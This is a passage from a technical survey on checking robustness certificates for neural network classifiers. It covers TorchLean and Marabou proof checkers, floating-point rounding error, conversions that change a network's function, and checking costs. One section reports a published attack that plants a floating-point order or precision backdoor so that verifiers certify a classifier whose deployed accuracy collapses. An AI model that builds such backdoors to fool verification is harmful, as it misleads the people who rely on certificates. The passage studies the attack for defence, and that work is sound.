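Exact fractions need the least extra proof because they obey the same laws as the real numbers in the theorem. But they get longer with every multiplication and can't represent most values of functions like the sigmoid.

Outward rounding keeps numbers short but makes the checker's rules more complicated. Rounding the slope and constant of an upper line upwards separately can make the line too low where h is negative. With l = −1 and u = 2, the upper line is (2/3)·h + 2/3. If a program rounds the slope up to 0.667 and leaves the constant at 2/3, the line's height at h = −1 is about −0.0003, which is below the ReLU's output of 0. A safe rule is to take any rounded slope s and choose a constant at least as large as both −s·l and u − s·u, each rounded upwards. The line is then high enough at both ends of the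 interval and, because the ReLU is convex, everywhere in between. A soundness proof for an outward-rounding checker has to include an argument of this kind for every operation.

A checker could instead use ordinary floating point and accept a margin only if it exceeds a proven limit on the total rounding error. George and colleagues provide a method for computing such limits in TorchLean, which treats each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding. A lemma for each operation bounds the error in its result given the errors in its inputs, and induction over the graph combines these bounds. The checker would reject the example if the limit were at least 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. No fixed limit is safe for every network, so the limit has to depend on the weights. In the network with the constant 10¹⁷ that exploited a solver's rounding, the error was 1.

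Floating point also has a special value called "not a number", which results from subtracting infinity from infinity. Testing whether this value is at most 0 returns false, and so does testing whether it is above 0. A checker that rejects only bounds that are at most 0 would therefore accept it. Accepting only bounds above 0 avoids the problem.

TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic, IEEE32Exec, defines the core operations, such as addition and multiplication, bit by bit in Lean, including the special values. For some other functions, such as trigonometric ones, TorchLean may use Lean's built-in floating-point numbers and round the result to 32 bits, and the user then has to trust that code. George and colleagues used IEEE32Exec to build interval arithmetic with outward rounding, and proved for each operation that the computed interval encloses the exact real-number result. If a checker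 for ReLU networks used these intervals throughout, a theorem could cover the numbers it actually computes.

### What has been proved about TorchLean

The strongest results in TorchLean concern intervals. George and colleagues prove one theorem about interval certificates, covering the local checks described in the replay section, and another about TorchLean's own IBP program, which needs no certificate. The second theorem assumes that the graph consists of supported operations, that every parent comes before its children, and that the input lies in its box. Under these assumptions, if the evaluator returns a value for a node and the IBP program returns an interval for it, the value lies in the interval.

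For CROWN-style bounds, the central results concern transfer rules, which carry bounds through a single operation. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, the slope α is between 0 and 1, and the claimed phase (active, inactive or unstable) agrees with l and u, then the ReLU's output lies between the two lines that the rule selects. TorchLean's manual lists this result in two versions, with and without phases. The theorem for whole affine certificates takes this fact about ReLUs as a premise.

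The manual also lists the operations for which the interval theorem holds:

- inputs, constants, and an operation that matters only in training;
- addition, subtraction and elementwise multiplication;
- linear layers and matrix multiplication with stored weights;
- ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine.

This is enough for a fully connected classifier. Convolution, pooling and softmax are missing, although TorchLean can compute bounds for networks that contain convolutions or softmax. According to the manual, users can run such networks and inspect the bounds but shouldn't treat them as proved. Some rules for curved functions are heuristics, and the code marks them as not guaranteed to enclose the true values.

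TorchLean's soundness theorem therefore doesn't cover average pooling, the operation involved in the auto_LiRPA error. Convolution and average pooling are both linear, so a user could rewrite them as large linear layers, which the theorem does cover. Somebody would then have to prove, or trust, that the rewritten network computes the same function. TorchLean has a theorem of this type for another step, showing that translating a model written in TorchLean into a graph doesn't change its output. So far, that theorem covers simple forward programs, but not every program that TorchLean accepts.

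### What "Lean-verified" means

George and colleagues describe the Lean results on their 30 digit queries as "Lean-verified". These results came from running a compiled Lean program, not from Lean's kernel checking a proof of each property. A Python script first converted the networks and properties to a simple file format. The Lean program then read the files, computed bounds in 64-bit floating point, and reported a property as proved if the bounds ruled out every counterexample.

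The kernel had checked TorchLean's general theorems beforehand, but those theorems don't quite cover these results. The IBP program, which has a soundness theorem, proved none of the 30 properties, and all six successes came from CROWN's backward pass. The paper describes its IBP layer as proved sound but doesn't describe the backward pass that way. The manual's transfer theorems concern the forward, node-by-node form of CROWN.

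The arithmetic leaves another gap. Lean's fast floating-point numbers are, in the paper's words, "opaque to the kernel". Code outside Lean's logic carries out the operations, so the kernel can't evaluate even 1.0 + 1.0 without an extra assumption. TorchLean lets users state such an assumption explicitly, for instance that the computer's 32-bit operations agree with IEEE32Exec. Readers can then see the condition under which the theorem holds. This example assumption doesn't apply to the benchmark, which used 64-bit numbers.

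The gap would remain even on a processor that followed the floating-point standard perfectly, because it would still round to the nearest representable number. The informal version of the IBP theorem in TorchLean's manual requires the program's numbers to behave as intended, which for interval bounds means that every computed interval must contain the exact one. Rounding to nearest can break this requirement, as the example with 1/3 shows.

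In these rows, "Lean-verified" therefore means that a program written in Lean, with proofs for some of its rules, found bounds that are good enough if its arithmetic made no harmful errors. The six properties are probably true, because rounding changes the verdict only if a bound is extremely close to 0 or the weights are extreme. George and colleagues disclose their choice of arithmetic and explain that they wanted to demonstrate the interface to standard benchmarks. Their manual recommends always saying what has been verified, such as a shape check, an interval bound or an imported certificate. A more accurate label for these rows would be "Computed in Lean with unverified floating point".

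### Proving the certifier instead

If a program that computes bounds has a soundness proof, its bounds don't need a certificate. TorchLean's IBP program is close to meeting this standard, except for its arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues went further in 2025 by writing a robustness certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification.

Their certifier uses a number K such that moving a distance d from an input changes the margin by at most Kd. If the margin at that input is m, it stays positive at every distance below m/K. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a valid K, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so they can be ignored.

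In the running example, the hidden layer has norm √2. For m_1, the last layer has weights −1 and 1, so its norm is also √2, and K = 2. The margin at the center of the box is 1.6, and no corner is more than 0.708 away. The margin is therefore at least 1.6 − 2 × 0.708 = 0.184 throughout the box, which is a better bound than CROWN's 0.1. For m_2, the margin is 0.8 at the center and K is about 1.58, which gives a bound of about −0.32. This method therefore fails to prove that m_2 is positive, while α-CROWN finds its exact minimum of 0.3.

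The code for such a certifier is short but easy to get wrong. Power iteration, a common way to compute a norm, approaches the right value from below, so a program that stops early gets a K that is too small and may certify a false property. A proof that the code is correct rules out this error.

ProveSound, also from 2025, automates part of the work. A developer writes a certifier's bound rules in a small special-purpose language, and the tool uses an SMT solver to prove that no rule can produce a false bound. This protects against mathematical mistakes in new rules without requiring an expert in proof assistants. But the proof covers only the rule as written in that language, so a separate, faster implementation for a graphics card could still contain an error.

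A proved certifier suits simple methods that a user wants to run many times, perhaps on every input that a deployed classifier receives. The user doesn't have to store certificates or maintain a file format. The approach works less well for the strongest solvers, whose code is large and changes often. Desmartin and colleagues note that SMT solvers face the same problem and that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified one in a proof assistant. With certificates, developers can change the solver's search without invalidating the checker's proof.

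Much of the proof work serves both approaches. If someone proves a CROWN program sound for every permitted choice of slopes, the same theorem applies whether the program picks the slopes by a fixed rule, as a certifier, or reads them from a file, as a certificate checker. In the running example, CROWN's default slope fails for m_2, but the same program succeeds if it reads a better slope from a file.

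## Does an accepted certificate hold for the network that is deployed?

An accepted certificate proves that a mathematical function has positive margins on a box of inputs. However carefully a checker verifies that statement, the deployed system can still misclassify an input, because its arithmetic rounds, it may compute a different function from the one in the proof, and the box may not match the inputs that matter.

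### The same weights can give different logits

A deployed network computes long sums in floating point. The result can depend on the order of the additions, as it did in the toy network with the constant 10¹⁷. It can also depend on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, doesn't fully specify the order of arithmetic operations. Graphics processors split each sum among parallel threads, and some runtimes choose between several convolution algorithms while the program runs.

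*No Soundness in the Real World* uses this freedom to build an attack. It adds a detector to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The detector is a unit with constant inputs, so its output depends only on how the computer adds up its weights. If the output differs from the expected one, a backdoor changes the network's predictions and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The input image does not affect whether the backdoor is triggered. In the table, ω is 2⁵³ for 64-bit arithmetic and 2²⁴ for 32-bit.

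| Backdoor | Sum in the detector | Left-to-right result | Environments that trigger it | Verifier setups fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0, or 1 at higher precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as the attacker chooses | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1 | four times ω/4, then 1, then four times −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 512 times 2/512, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
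| Order 3 | 512 times 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The eight environments combine two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. Batch size alone can change a network's accuracy. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the Order 1 network had 0.11% accuracy with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten.

The ten setups cover eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and three configurations of β-CROWN. A setup passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All ten passed on Order 1, because interval arithmetic in the default order produces an interval that contains the trigger values. Four also passed on Order 2, though they weren't guaranteed to. They may have used wider intervals or happened to add in a different order.

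The Order 3 backdoor never activated in any environment, so that column shows only that the verifiers don't cover every possible order. The precision result matters more in practice, because people run 64-bit verifiers on networks they will use at 32-bit precision.

Rounding outwards fully accounts for rounding error only if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program. The sum (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ is exactly 2⁵³ + 2, so interval arithmetic returns an interval containing only that number. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately gets 2⁵³, which is outside the interval, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard and concludes that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

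### Do ordinary networks fail too?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for failures without a planted detector. Murray tested the certifier by Tobler and colleagues from the previous section. It computes in exact fractions, so any failure must come from rounding in the network. Its constant K usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall within the certified distance (the radius), which might have left enough slack to absorb the rounding.

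An accepted certificate can fail to hold for the deployed network. Murray's search crosses the boundary between two classes, then moves back towards the original image by repeated halving. For all three classifiers tested (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs), it found two inputs that are covered by the certificate but that the deployed network classifies differently.

| Arithmetic | Radii of the refuted certificates |
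|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The usual radii for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3, so the 32-bit counterexamples have no practical importance. The largest radius for a 16-bit counterexample is about a sixteenth of the smallest usual one, so the 16-bit cases are harder to dismiss. A second search used the usual radii and ordinary 8-bit images and found no counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic.

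Murray then changed the digit classifier by adding 10⁶ to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the change almost cancels. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius. But the output layer now adds huge numbers, and their rounding errors are large compared with the margins. For 24 of the certified images, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave 204 and 370 such images. Rounding is therefore harmless for many ordinary networks, but a certificate about exact arithmetic doesn't show that it is harmless for a given network.

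### How large a margin is enough?

If the rounding error has a proven limit, a sufficiently large margin covers it. Let z_k(x) be the exact logit of class k and ẑ_k(x) the logit that the deployed program computes. Suppose they differ by at most δ for every class and every input in the box that the program can receive. If the certificate proves m_j(x) ≥ L_j, then

ẑ_c(x) − ẑ_j(x) ≥ (z_c(x) − δ) − (z_j(x) + δ) = m_j(x) − 2δ ≥ L_j − 2δ.

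So if L_j > 2δ for every rival class j, the deployed program outputs class c throughout the box. The factor is 2 because the errors in the two logits can have opposite signs. Comparing the logits adds no further error.

Measuring the error on some test images isn't enough, because δ must hold for the whole box. It can be bounded layer by layer. Let u be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. Take a unit that computes w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n + b, where |v_i| is at most V_i on the box and the computed v_i is wrong by at most e_i. The computed sum is then wrong by at most

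Σ|w_i|·e_i + γ·(Σ|w_i|·(V_i + e_i) + |b|), with γ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

The first part is the error carried over from the previous layer, and the second is new rounding error. Each product passes through at most n + 1 roundings, one for the multiplication and up to n for the additions, whatever their order. ReLU doesn't round and never increases an error. The calculation starts with e_i = 0 at the inputs and continues to the logits. The limits V_i can come from the intervals the checker has already confirmed. A complete proof also has to rule out overflow and allow for a small absolute error in numbers close to 0. Murray proves bounds of this kind in the proof assistant Rocq, using vector norms instead of a separate limit for each unit.

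In the running example, each hidden unit has an error of at most about 6u. These errors contribute up to 9u to the error in the logit z_2 = 0.5·a_2 − a_1 + 0.3, and computing the logit adds up to 6.9u. The other two logits have smaller errors, so δ is about 16u. The bounds that must still hold are m_1 ≥ 0.1 and m_2 ≥ 0.3.

| Format | u | 2δ |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
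| 16-bit | 0.00049 | 0.016 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.13 |

The first three formats are safe. But with bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, 2δ exceeds the bound on m_1. The proof still works if each logit has its own error limit. These limits are about 0.054 for z_0 and 0.036 for z_1, and their sum of 0.09 is just below 0.1.

This method also handles the Order 3 backdoor without searching for the worst order. The absolute values of the terms in that sum add up to about 2⁵⁴, and γ is about 514 × 2⁻⁵³, so the formula allows an error of about 1,028. The exact sum is 512, so a computed result of 0 is within the allowed error, and a certificate that has to cover this error would fail.

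### Why the error bound may be too loose

The formula assumes that every rounding error is in the same direction. In practice many cancel, and the total for n additions tends to grow like √n instead of n, a 32-fold difference for a layer with 1,024 inputs. The formula also ignores the signs of the weights. If the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to 10, errors from earlier layers may grow tenfold per layer, or a millionfold over six layers. Murray's norms account for some of the cancellation, but they still combine worst cases from layer to layer.

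The table gives the share of test images that Murray could certify for 32-bit networks. The last column shows measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
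| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last two networks have the same architecture, so size doesn't explain the difference. Rounding error depends on how large the numbers in the image are, while the margin that exact arithmetic requires depends on the radius. The norm of the image plus the radius is about 207 times the radius for a colour photograph and 35 times for a character.

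The measurements help because a 64-bit run is almost exact. Comparing it with the 32-bit run gives the actual rounding error at the original image. The 64-bit run also gives the size of the hidden values at that image, and a bound on how fast those values can change then limits their size across the whole region.

The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. For the colour photographs, the number of inputs (3,072) times u = 2⁻¹¹ is already 1.5, which makes the bound useless. It is still unknown whether the networks themselves fail in 16-bit arithmetic at the usual radii, because the counterexamples at that precision had small radii and Murray's search at the usual radii used 32-bit arithmetic.

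The theorem also assumes that the computer rounds every operation separately, as the floating-point standard prescribes. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time on an ordinary processor, and avoided TensorFlow because it replaces very small numbers with 0. The main theory does not cover fused operations or special accelerator arithmetic. The program that applies the theorem has no correctness proof.

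### Putting the arithmetic into the theorem

A theorem can describe the floating-point program itself instead of bounding its distance from exact arithmetic. TorchLean's IEEE32Exec, the bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, makes such theorems possible. George and colleagues prove that each of its core operations returns the exact result rounded to 32 bits, as long as no overflow or special value occurs. They extend the proof to whole expressions, so error bounds from a simple model that computes each operation exactly and then rounds also apply to IEEE32Exec.

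The deployed computer is still only assumed to agree with IEEE32Exec. For a graphics processor, this assumption has to cover the order of additions, the rounding mode, the memory layout and whether repeated runs give the same result. Tests can support the assumption but can't prove it.

Running IEEE32Exec in the deployed system would remove most of the assumption, but it is far too slow. In one experiment on neural controllers, a step that took PyTorch 0.015 seconds took about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec.

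### Is it the same function?

A certificate is about the graph that the user gave to the checker. Engineers usually train a network in one program, convert it to ONNX for the verifier, and deploy it in a third form. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. They also note that ONNX has no formal definition of its operators. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers to other software for details of several other operators. There are many ways for the function to change:

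- **Missing branches.** Some exporters record the operations of one run on an example input. If the model's code inverts dark images and the example is bright, the exported graph has no inversion.
- **Padding.** Suppose an average-pooling window at the corner of an image covers one real pixel of value 1 and three padding zeros. The average is 0.25 if the program counts the zeros and 1 if it doesn't. If the margin is this average minus 0.5, the certificate may prove a margin of 0.5 while the deployed network has −0.25.
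- **Operator versions.** ONNX numbers its sets of operator definitions, and a program that applies the wrong version may compute something else.
- **Preprocessing.** Many systems rescale pixels before the network receives them. If the program divides each pixel by 0.25, a certificate for changes of 0.01 at the network's input covers pixel changes of only 0.0025.
- **Converted weights.** In bfloat16, the constant 0.6 becomes 0.6015625. Some runtimes also merge neighbouring layers, which creates weights that are in no file.

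A checker can't detect these mistakes, because it receives the same wrong graph as the producer. Running both versions on many inputs and comparing the logits will catch most of them, though the missing inversion shows up only if the test set contains a dark image.

TorchLean's shared graph removes disagreements about padding or operator versions if the deployed system runs that graph. If a company checks a network in TorchLean but deploys it in PyTorch, the conversion can reintroduce them. The certificate covers preprocessing only if it is part of the graph. TorchLean's fast GPU code has not been proved to match the graph.

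A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If a certificate includes a hash of the weights, the operator can confirm that nobody has retrained, swapped or damaged them since the check. The hash should also cover the graph, the preprocessing settings and the property, because the same weights with different padding form a different network. A hash can't confirm that the software interprets the file correctly. The Order 1 network has the same hash whether its accuracy is 98.11% or 0.11%. Converting a file to another format changes its hash even if the function stays the same, so someone has to show that the conversion preserves the function.

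### Is the box the right one?

A certificate can be true of the deployed network but prove the wrong property, for example because the box contains images that should have a different label. If two images with different correct classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them lies in both boxes. The network gives that image only one class, so no correct verifier can certify both boxes for their correct classes. With ε = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies in the box around every image.

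*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, examines how often this matters at common settings. They ran αβ-CROWN on about 1,000 images per network and checked the counterexamples it found. For a digit classifier with ε = 0.03, a person judged the network's new label acceptable in 79 of 695 counterexamples, for instance when a changed 0 also looked like a 6. That is 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. For a classifier of colour photographs, the count was 35 of 615 (5.7%).

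Verification failed on these boxes, so they don't show how many accepted certificates have the same problem. But a network that kept the original label throughout such a box would get a certificate for a label that is debatable, or even wrong, on some of the images.

Afzal and colleagues suggest listing the labels that at least three of nine other classifiers give the original image, and requiring the network to output one of them throughout the box. To prove this, a certificate must show that, in each leaf, every class outside the list scores lower than some class on the list. For the digit classifier, the number of certified images rose from 294 to 307, and 22 of the remaining 682 counterexamples had an acceptable label. However, the property now depends on other networks, which may share a mistake.

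The box may also be too small to include realistic changes to the input. If a photograph becomes 10% brighter, a pixel at 0.8 rises to 0.88, far outside a box with ε = 0.01. Enlarging ε to 0.08 would admit a great deal of noise that never occurs. It is better to build the brightness change into the network by writing the image as (1 + t)·x̂, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. This adds one linear layer with a single input, t, so the usual methods can bound the margins over the whole range. If pixels can't exceed 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − y) caps a pixel value y at 1. The certificate then covers changes in brightness, but not brightness combined with noise unless the noise has inputs of its own.

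Some boxes contain inputs that have no meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. A box from 0 to 1 also contains 0.97, and a counterexample there would be irrelevant. An accepted certificate remains valid, but the extra inputs can make it impossible to prove a property that holds for all meaningful inputs. Checking 0 and 1 separately avoids this, but requires up to 2^k boxes for k such inputs.

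Nobody has a mathematical description of all the images that a classifier will receive, so specifications use small boxes around known images. A new photograph will usually lie outside all of these boxes. Certificates for thousands of test images are good statistical evidence about similar photographs, but they prove nothing about photographs outside the boxes. Networks with a few physical inputs are easier to specify. For example, a certificate for the ACAS Xu property covers every approach within the property's intervals, including those that no test flight has recorded.

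## What does checking cost, and how large a network does it reach?

The largest network in the published measurements of Marabou's and TorchLean's checkers is a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs each and about 570,000 weights. Marabou takes more than 20 minutes, on average, to prove that one rival class can't get the top score, and checking such a proof originally took even longer than finding it. TorchLean's fastest published check takes a fraction of a millisecond, but on a network with no hidden layers.

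### The measurements

The two TorchLean rows in the table come from George and colleagues, and the 2022 row comes from Isac and colleagues. The 2025 rows come from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, and their arrows show the effect of removing unneeded lemmas from Marabou's proofs. A dash means the published results include no figure.

| System and network | Property | Producer time | Certificate size | Checking time | Accepted |
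|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean, linear digit classifier | same class for ε = 0.02 | – | – | 0.032 ms | 318 of 360 |
| TorchLean, fully connected digit classifiers | 30 competition-style queries | – | – | 14.2 s for the set | 6 of 30 |
| Marabou 2022, ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | steering advice | – | about 12,900 leaves | – | 97 of 113 |
| Marabou 2025, ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | steering advice | 266 → 295 s | 302,021 → 52,890 vectors | 66 → 7.8 s | 104 of 136 |
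| Marabou 2025, controller certificates, 65 to 198 ReLUs | safety of a control system | 87 → 93 s | 163,592 → 51,284 vectors | 14 → 2.6 s | 5 of 6 |
| Marabou 2025, digit classifier, 1,750 ReLUs | one rival class can't win | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 49,202 → 8,820 vectors | 1,633 → 266 s | 122 of 189 |
| Marabou 2025, wine classifier, 112 units | robustness | 61 → 60 s | 55,343 → 34,853 vectors | 2.7 → 1.9 s | 162 of 165 |
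| Marabou 2025, robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | obstacle avoidance | 0.55 → 0.58 s | 25,550 → 8,017 vectors | 0.32 → 0.11 s | 214 of 214 |
| Marabou 2025, text classifiers, 128 ReLUs | robustness to changed wording | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 55,067 → 10,119 vectors | 5.9 → 0.96 s | 219 of 481 |

The measure in the last column varies by row. For TorchLean, it is the share of all images or queries. For Marabou in 2022, it is the share of "no counterexample" answers whose whole proof tree passed the check. For Marabou in 2025, it is the number of finished proofs among the queries for which the minimising version found no counterexample. The other proofs in that group ran out of time or memory; their certificates were not rejected.

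The times and sizes in the 2025 rows are averages over queries that every tested version solved, so they leave out the hardest queries. The producer times also include queries with a counterexample, for which Marabou builds part of a proof before it finds the counterexample.

### TorchLean: one easy case and one hard one

The linear classifier takes the 64 pixel values of an 8 × 8 image and returns ten logits. It classifies 349 of 360 test images correctly, and George and colleagues certify 318 of these for changes of up to 0.02 per input. The slowest check took 0.057 ms.

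A network without ReLUs needs no relaxation and no search. If the box isn't clipped, the smallest margin has an exact formula:

margin at the image − ε · Σ|w_c,i − w_j,i|,

where w_c and w_j are the weights of the correct class and the rival. The robustness theorem that George and colleagues use bounds the logits separately, which replaces |w_c,i − w_j,i| by |w_c,i| + |w_j,i|. For weights of 1 and 0.8, the formula subtracts 0.2ε and the theorem 1.8ε. Some of the 31 images that the network classifies correctly but the checker doesn't certify may therefore be robust after all. The example tests the path from an exported file to an accepted result, but it says little about how the checker copes with larger networks.

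The 30 queries about fully connected digit classifiers are a harder test.

| Program | Method | Proved or claimed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | IBP | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External, ordinary processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

The times appear to be totals for the set. If so, CROWN in Lean took about three quarters of a second per query, which is slow for small networks but usable. An NVIDIA A100 graphics processor barely sped up the external solver, probably because fixed overhead, such as loading the software, takes up most of the time on such a small set.

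George and colleagues do not report replaying α-CROWN's 13 results in the Lean checker, so accepting them still requires trusting the producer. Lean's own passes proved only 6 properties, so at least 7 of the 13 are unconfirmed by Lean.

### What producing a proof costs Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Recording proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. That slowdown comes from the bookkeeping alone. A user who normally relies on the tightening methods that Isac and colleagues had to switch off would lose more time, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

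The 77 leaves that failed the check were only about 0.005% of the total, but they caused 16 of the 113 proofs to fail, since an average proof had almost 13,000 leaves. cvc5 repaired each failed leaf in under 20 seconds, so all 77 repairs took less than 26 minutes. Isac and colleagues' wording leaves it unclear whether checking took about two thirds of the solving time or about one third.

Memory was a more serious constraint than time. In the 2025 tests, each ACAS Xu query had a limit of five hours and 16 GB of memory. Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. With minimisation, which finds the lemmas each leaf depends on and deletes the rest during the search, it never ran out of memory. It finished 107 proofs, up from 82, although 29 queries now ran out of time instead.

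The full minimiser, which also looks for lemmas that a proof doesn't need, made the ACAS Xu proofs about 11% smaller still but finished only 104. On the large digit classifier it finished 122 proofs, compared with 118 for the analysis alone. The wine classifier was the exception to the general gain, because its proofs shrank by only 37% and Marabou finished one fewer proof because of the extra bookkeeping.

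Minimisation costs solving time and saves checking time, so the best version depends on how many people will check the proof. For the large digit classifier, the averages are:

| Version | Solving | Checking | Total for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimisation | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | 2,911 s |
| Dependency analysis only | 1,263 s | 456 s | 1,719 s |
| Full minimisation | 1,583 s | 266 s | 1,849 s |

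The full minimiser takes 320 seconds longer than the dependency analysis alone to solve a query but saves 190 seconds per check, so it takes less time overall only with two or more checks.

These figures are for one wrong digit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* divided each robustness query into nine, one for each wrong digit, so certifying one image at the average speed takes about four hours of solving and 40 minutes of checking. The 189 queries cover only 21 images, and the results don't show how many of those images Marabou finished all nine proofs for.

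### What a proved checker adds

All the Marabou times given so far are for the C++ checker, which has not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues report that their Imandra version takes 4.56 to 4.76 times as long, on average, as the original verification and checking. That comparison includes Marabou's solving time, so the slowdown against the C++ checker alone must be larger.

The Imandra checker has also worked on smaller proofs, all under five megabytes. An ACAS Xu proof can be far bigger. Each of its vectors has one number per equation, or about 605 numbers for a network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs. At eight bytes per number, 302,021 vectors would take up 1.5 GB and 52,890 vectors about 0.26 GB. Many entries are 0, so Marabou could store the vectors in less space, but probably not in five megabytes.

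### Leaves and lemmas

The number of cases can matter more than the size of the network. The text classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, but Marabou still ran out of its 2 GB of memory on 208 of 1,080 queries, even with full minimisation. A vector for such a network has about 258 numbers, so 2 GB would hold roughly a million such vectors.

A replay check has the same problem, because it must repeat the bound calculation for every leaf. George and colleagues describe checking time as linear in the number of leaves. The linear classifier's check gives a rough idea of the speed. It needs at least 1,280 multiplications, two for each of 640 weights, and takes 0.032 ms, or at most 25 nanoseconds per multiplication.

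At that speed, one backward pass through the example from the section on replay, a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, would take about 0.2 seconds. Checking a proof with 1,000 leaves would take four minutes, and one with 100,000 leaves about six hours. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once, so a solver could produce such a proof much faster than a Lean program could check it on one processor core. But the leaves are independent, so several computers could share the checking.

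### Neurons and weights

Each step takes longer on larger networks. Based on the averages without minimisation, the C++ checker took about 0.2 ms per vector on ACAS Xu and 33 ms per vector on the large digit classifier, 150 times as long. The digit classifier has about six times as many ReLUs and 44 times as many weights. The remaining difference may come from how many nonzero entries the vectors have, since a vector with fewer of them combines fewer equations. The same effect could explain why minimisation cut the checking time on ACAS Xu by 88% but the number of vectors by only 82%.

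Replaying CROWN might be much faster for this digit classifier. If CROWN proves a query without splitting and the certificate contains the slopes for every hidden limit, the checker has to repeat two backward passes for each hidden unit beyond the first layer, about a billion multiplications in total. At the speed estimated above, this would take under half a minute, compared with 266 seconds for a minimised Marabou proof. Nobody has published this measurement, and the advantage disappears if the query needs many splits.

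### Dense affine bounds

TorchLean's node certificates store, for each value in the network, a lower and an upper formula in terms of the inputs. Even if a unit is connected to only a few others, its formula soon depends on most of the inputs. For a network with 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the storage is:

- 10,000 × 784 = 7.84 million coefficients for the lower formulas;
- another 7.84 million for the upper formulas;
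- 20,000 constants, two per neuron.

At eight bytes per number, this comes to about 125 MB for a single input box. The node format records each neuron both before and after its ReLU, which doubles the size to 250 MB. A proof with 1,000 leaves would need 250 GB if every leaf had its own formulas.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same 10,000 neurons would need 48 GB per box. A certificate containing only the slopes for the margin would still need at most 10,000 numbers, or 80 kB. Writing out every formula is therefore impractical for image classifiers of realistic size, but it remains possible to send only the slopes and have the checker recompute the formulas.

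### Exact arithmetic

Exact arithmetic takes more computation in some formats than in others. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, and an exact product needs as many bits as its factors combined. The Farkas test multiplies each multiplier by a weight and later by a limit, so a term needs about 160 bits, plus some extra because the terms in a sum differ in size. This number doesn't grow with the depth of the network.

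An exact CROWN replay multiplies the coefficients by a slope and a weight at every layer, which lengthens them by as many as 106 bits each time. After seven hidden layers, they can have nearly 800 bits. The checker could avoid this growth by rounding outwards after each layer, but the bound would be slightly weaker.

Simulating a processor's arithmetic inside a proof assistant is far slower than either. In the controller experiment described earlier, TorchLean's bit-by-bit model took about 80,000 times as long as PyTorch. The two runs also used different software, so the arithmetic may not account for the whole difference. But a checker that used this model throughout would be limited to tiny networks.

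### Networks that only uncertified verifiers reach

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* states that it includes every VNN-COMP benchmark to which the proof-producing version of Marabou "reasonably scales". Four of its six benchmarks come from the competition, and the largest network among them is a digit classifier with 1,750 ReLUs.

Verifiers that write no certificates reach much larger networks. αβ-CROWN's claimed proofs in the 2026 competition include the 123 about vision transformers mentioned earlier. The competition has also used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, as a benchmark since 2022. That is 240 times as many weights as in Marabou's largest digit classifier. VGG-16's inclusion shows the scale at which verifier developers are working, though verifiers may not be able to solve most queries about it.

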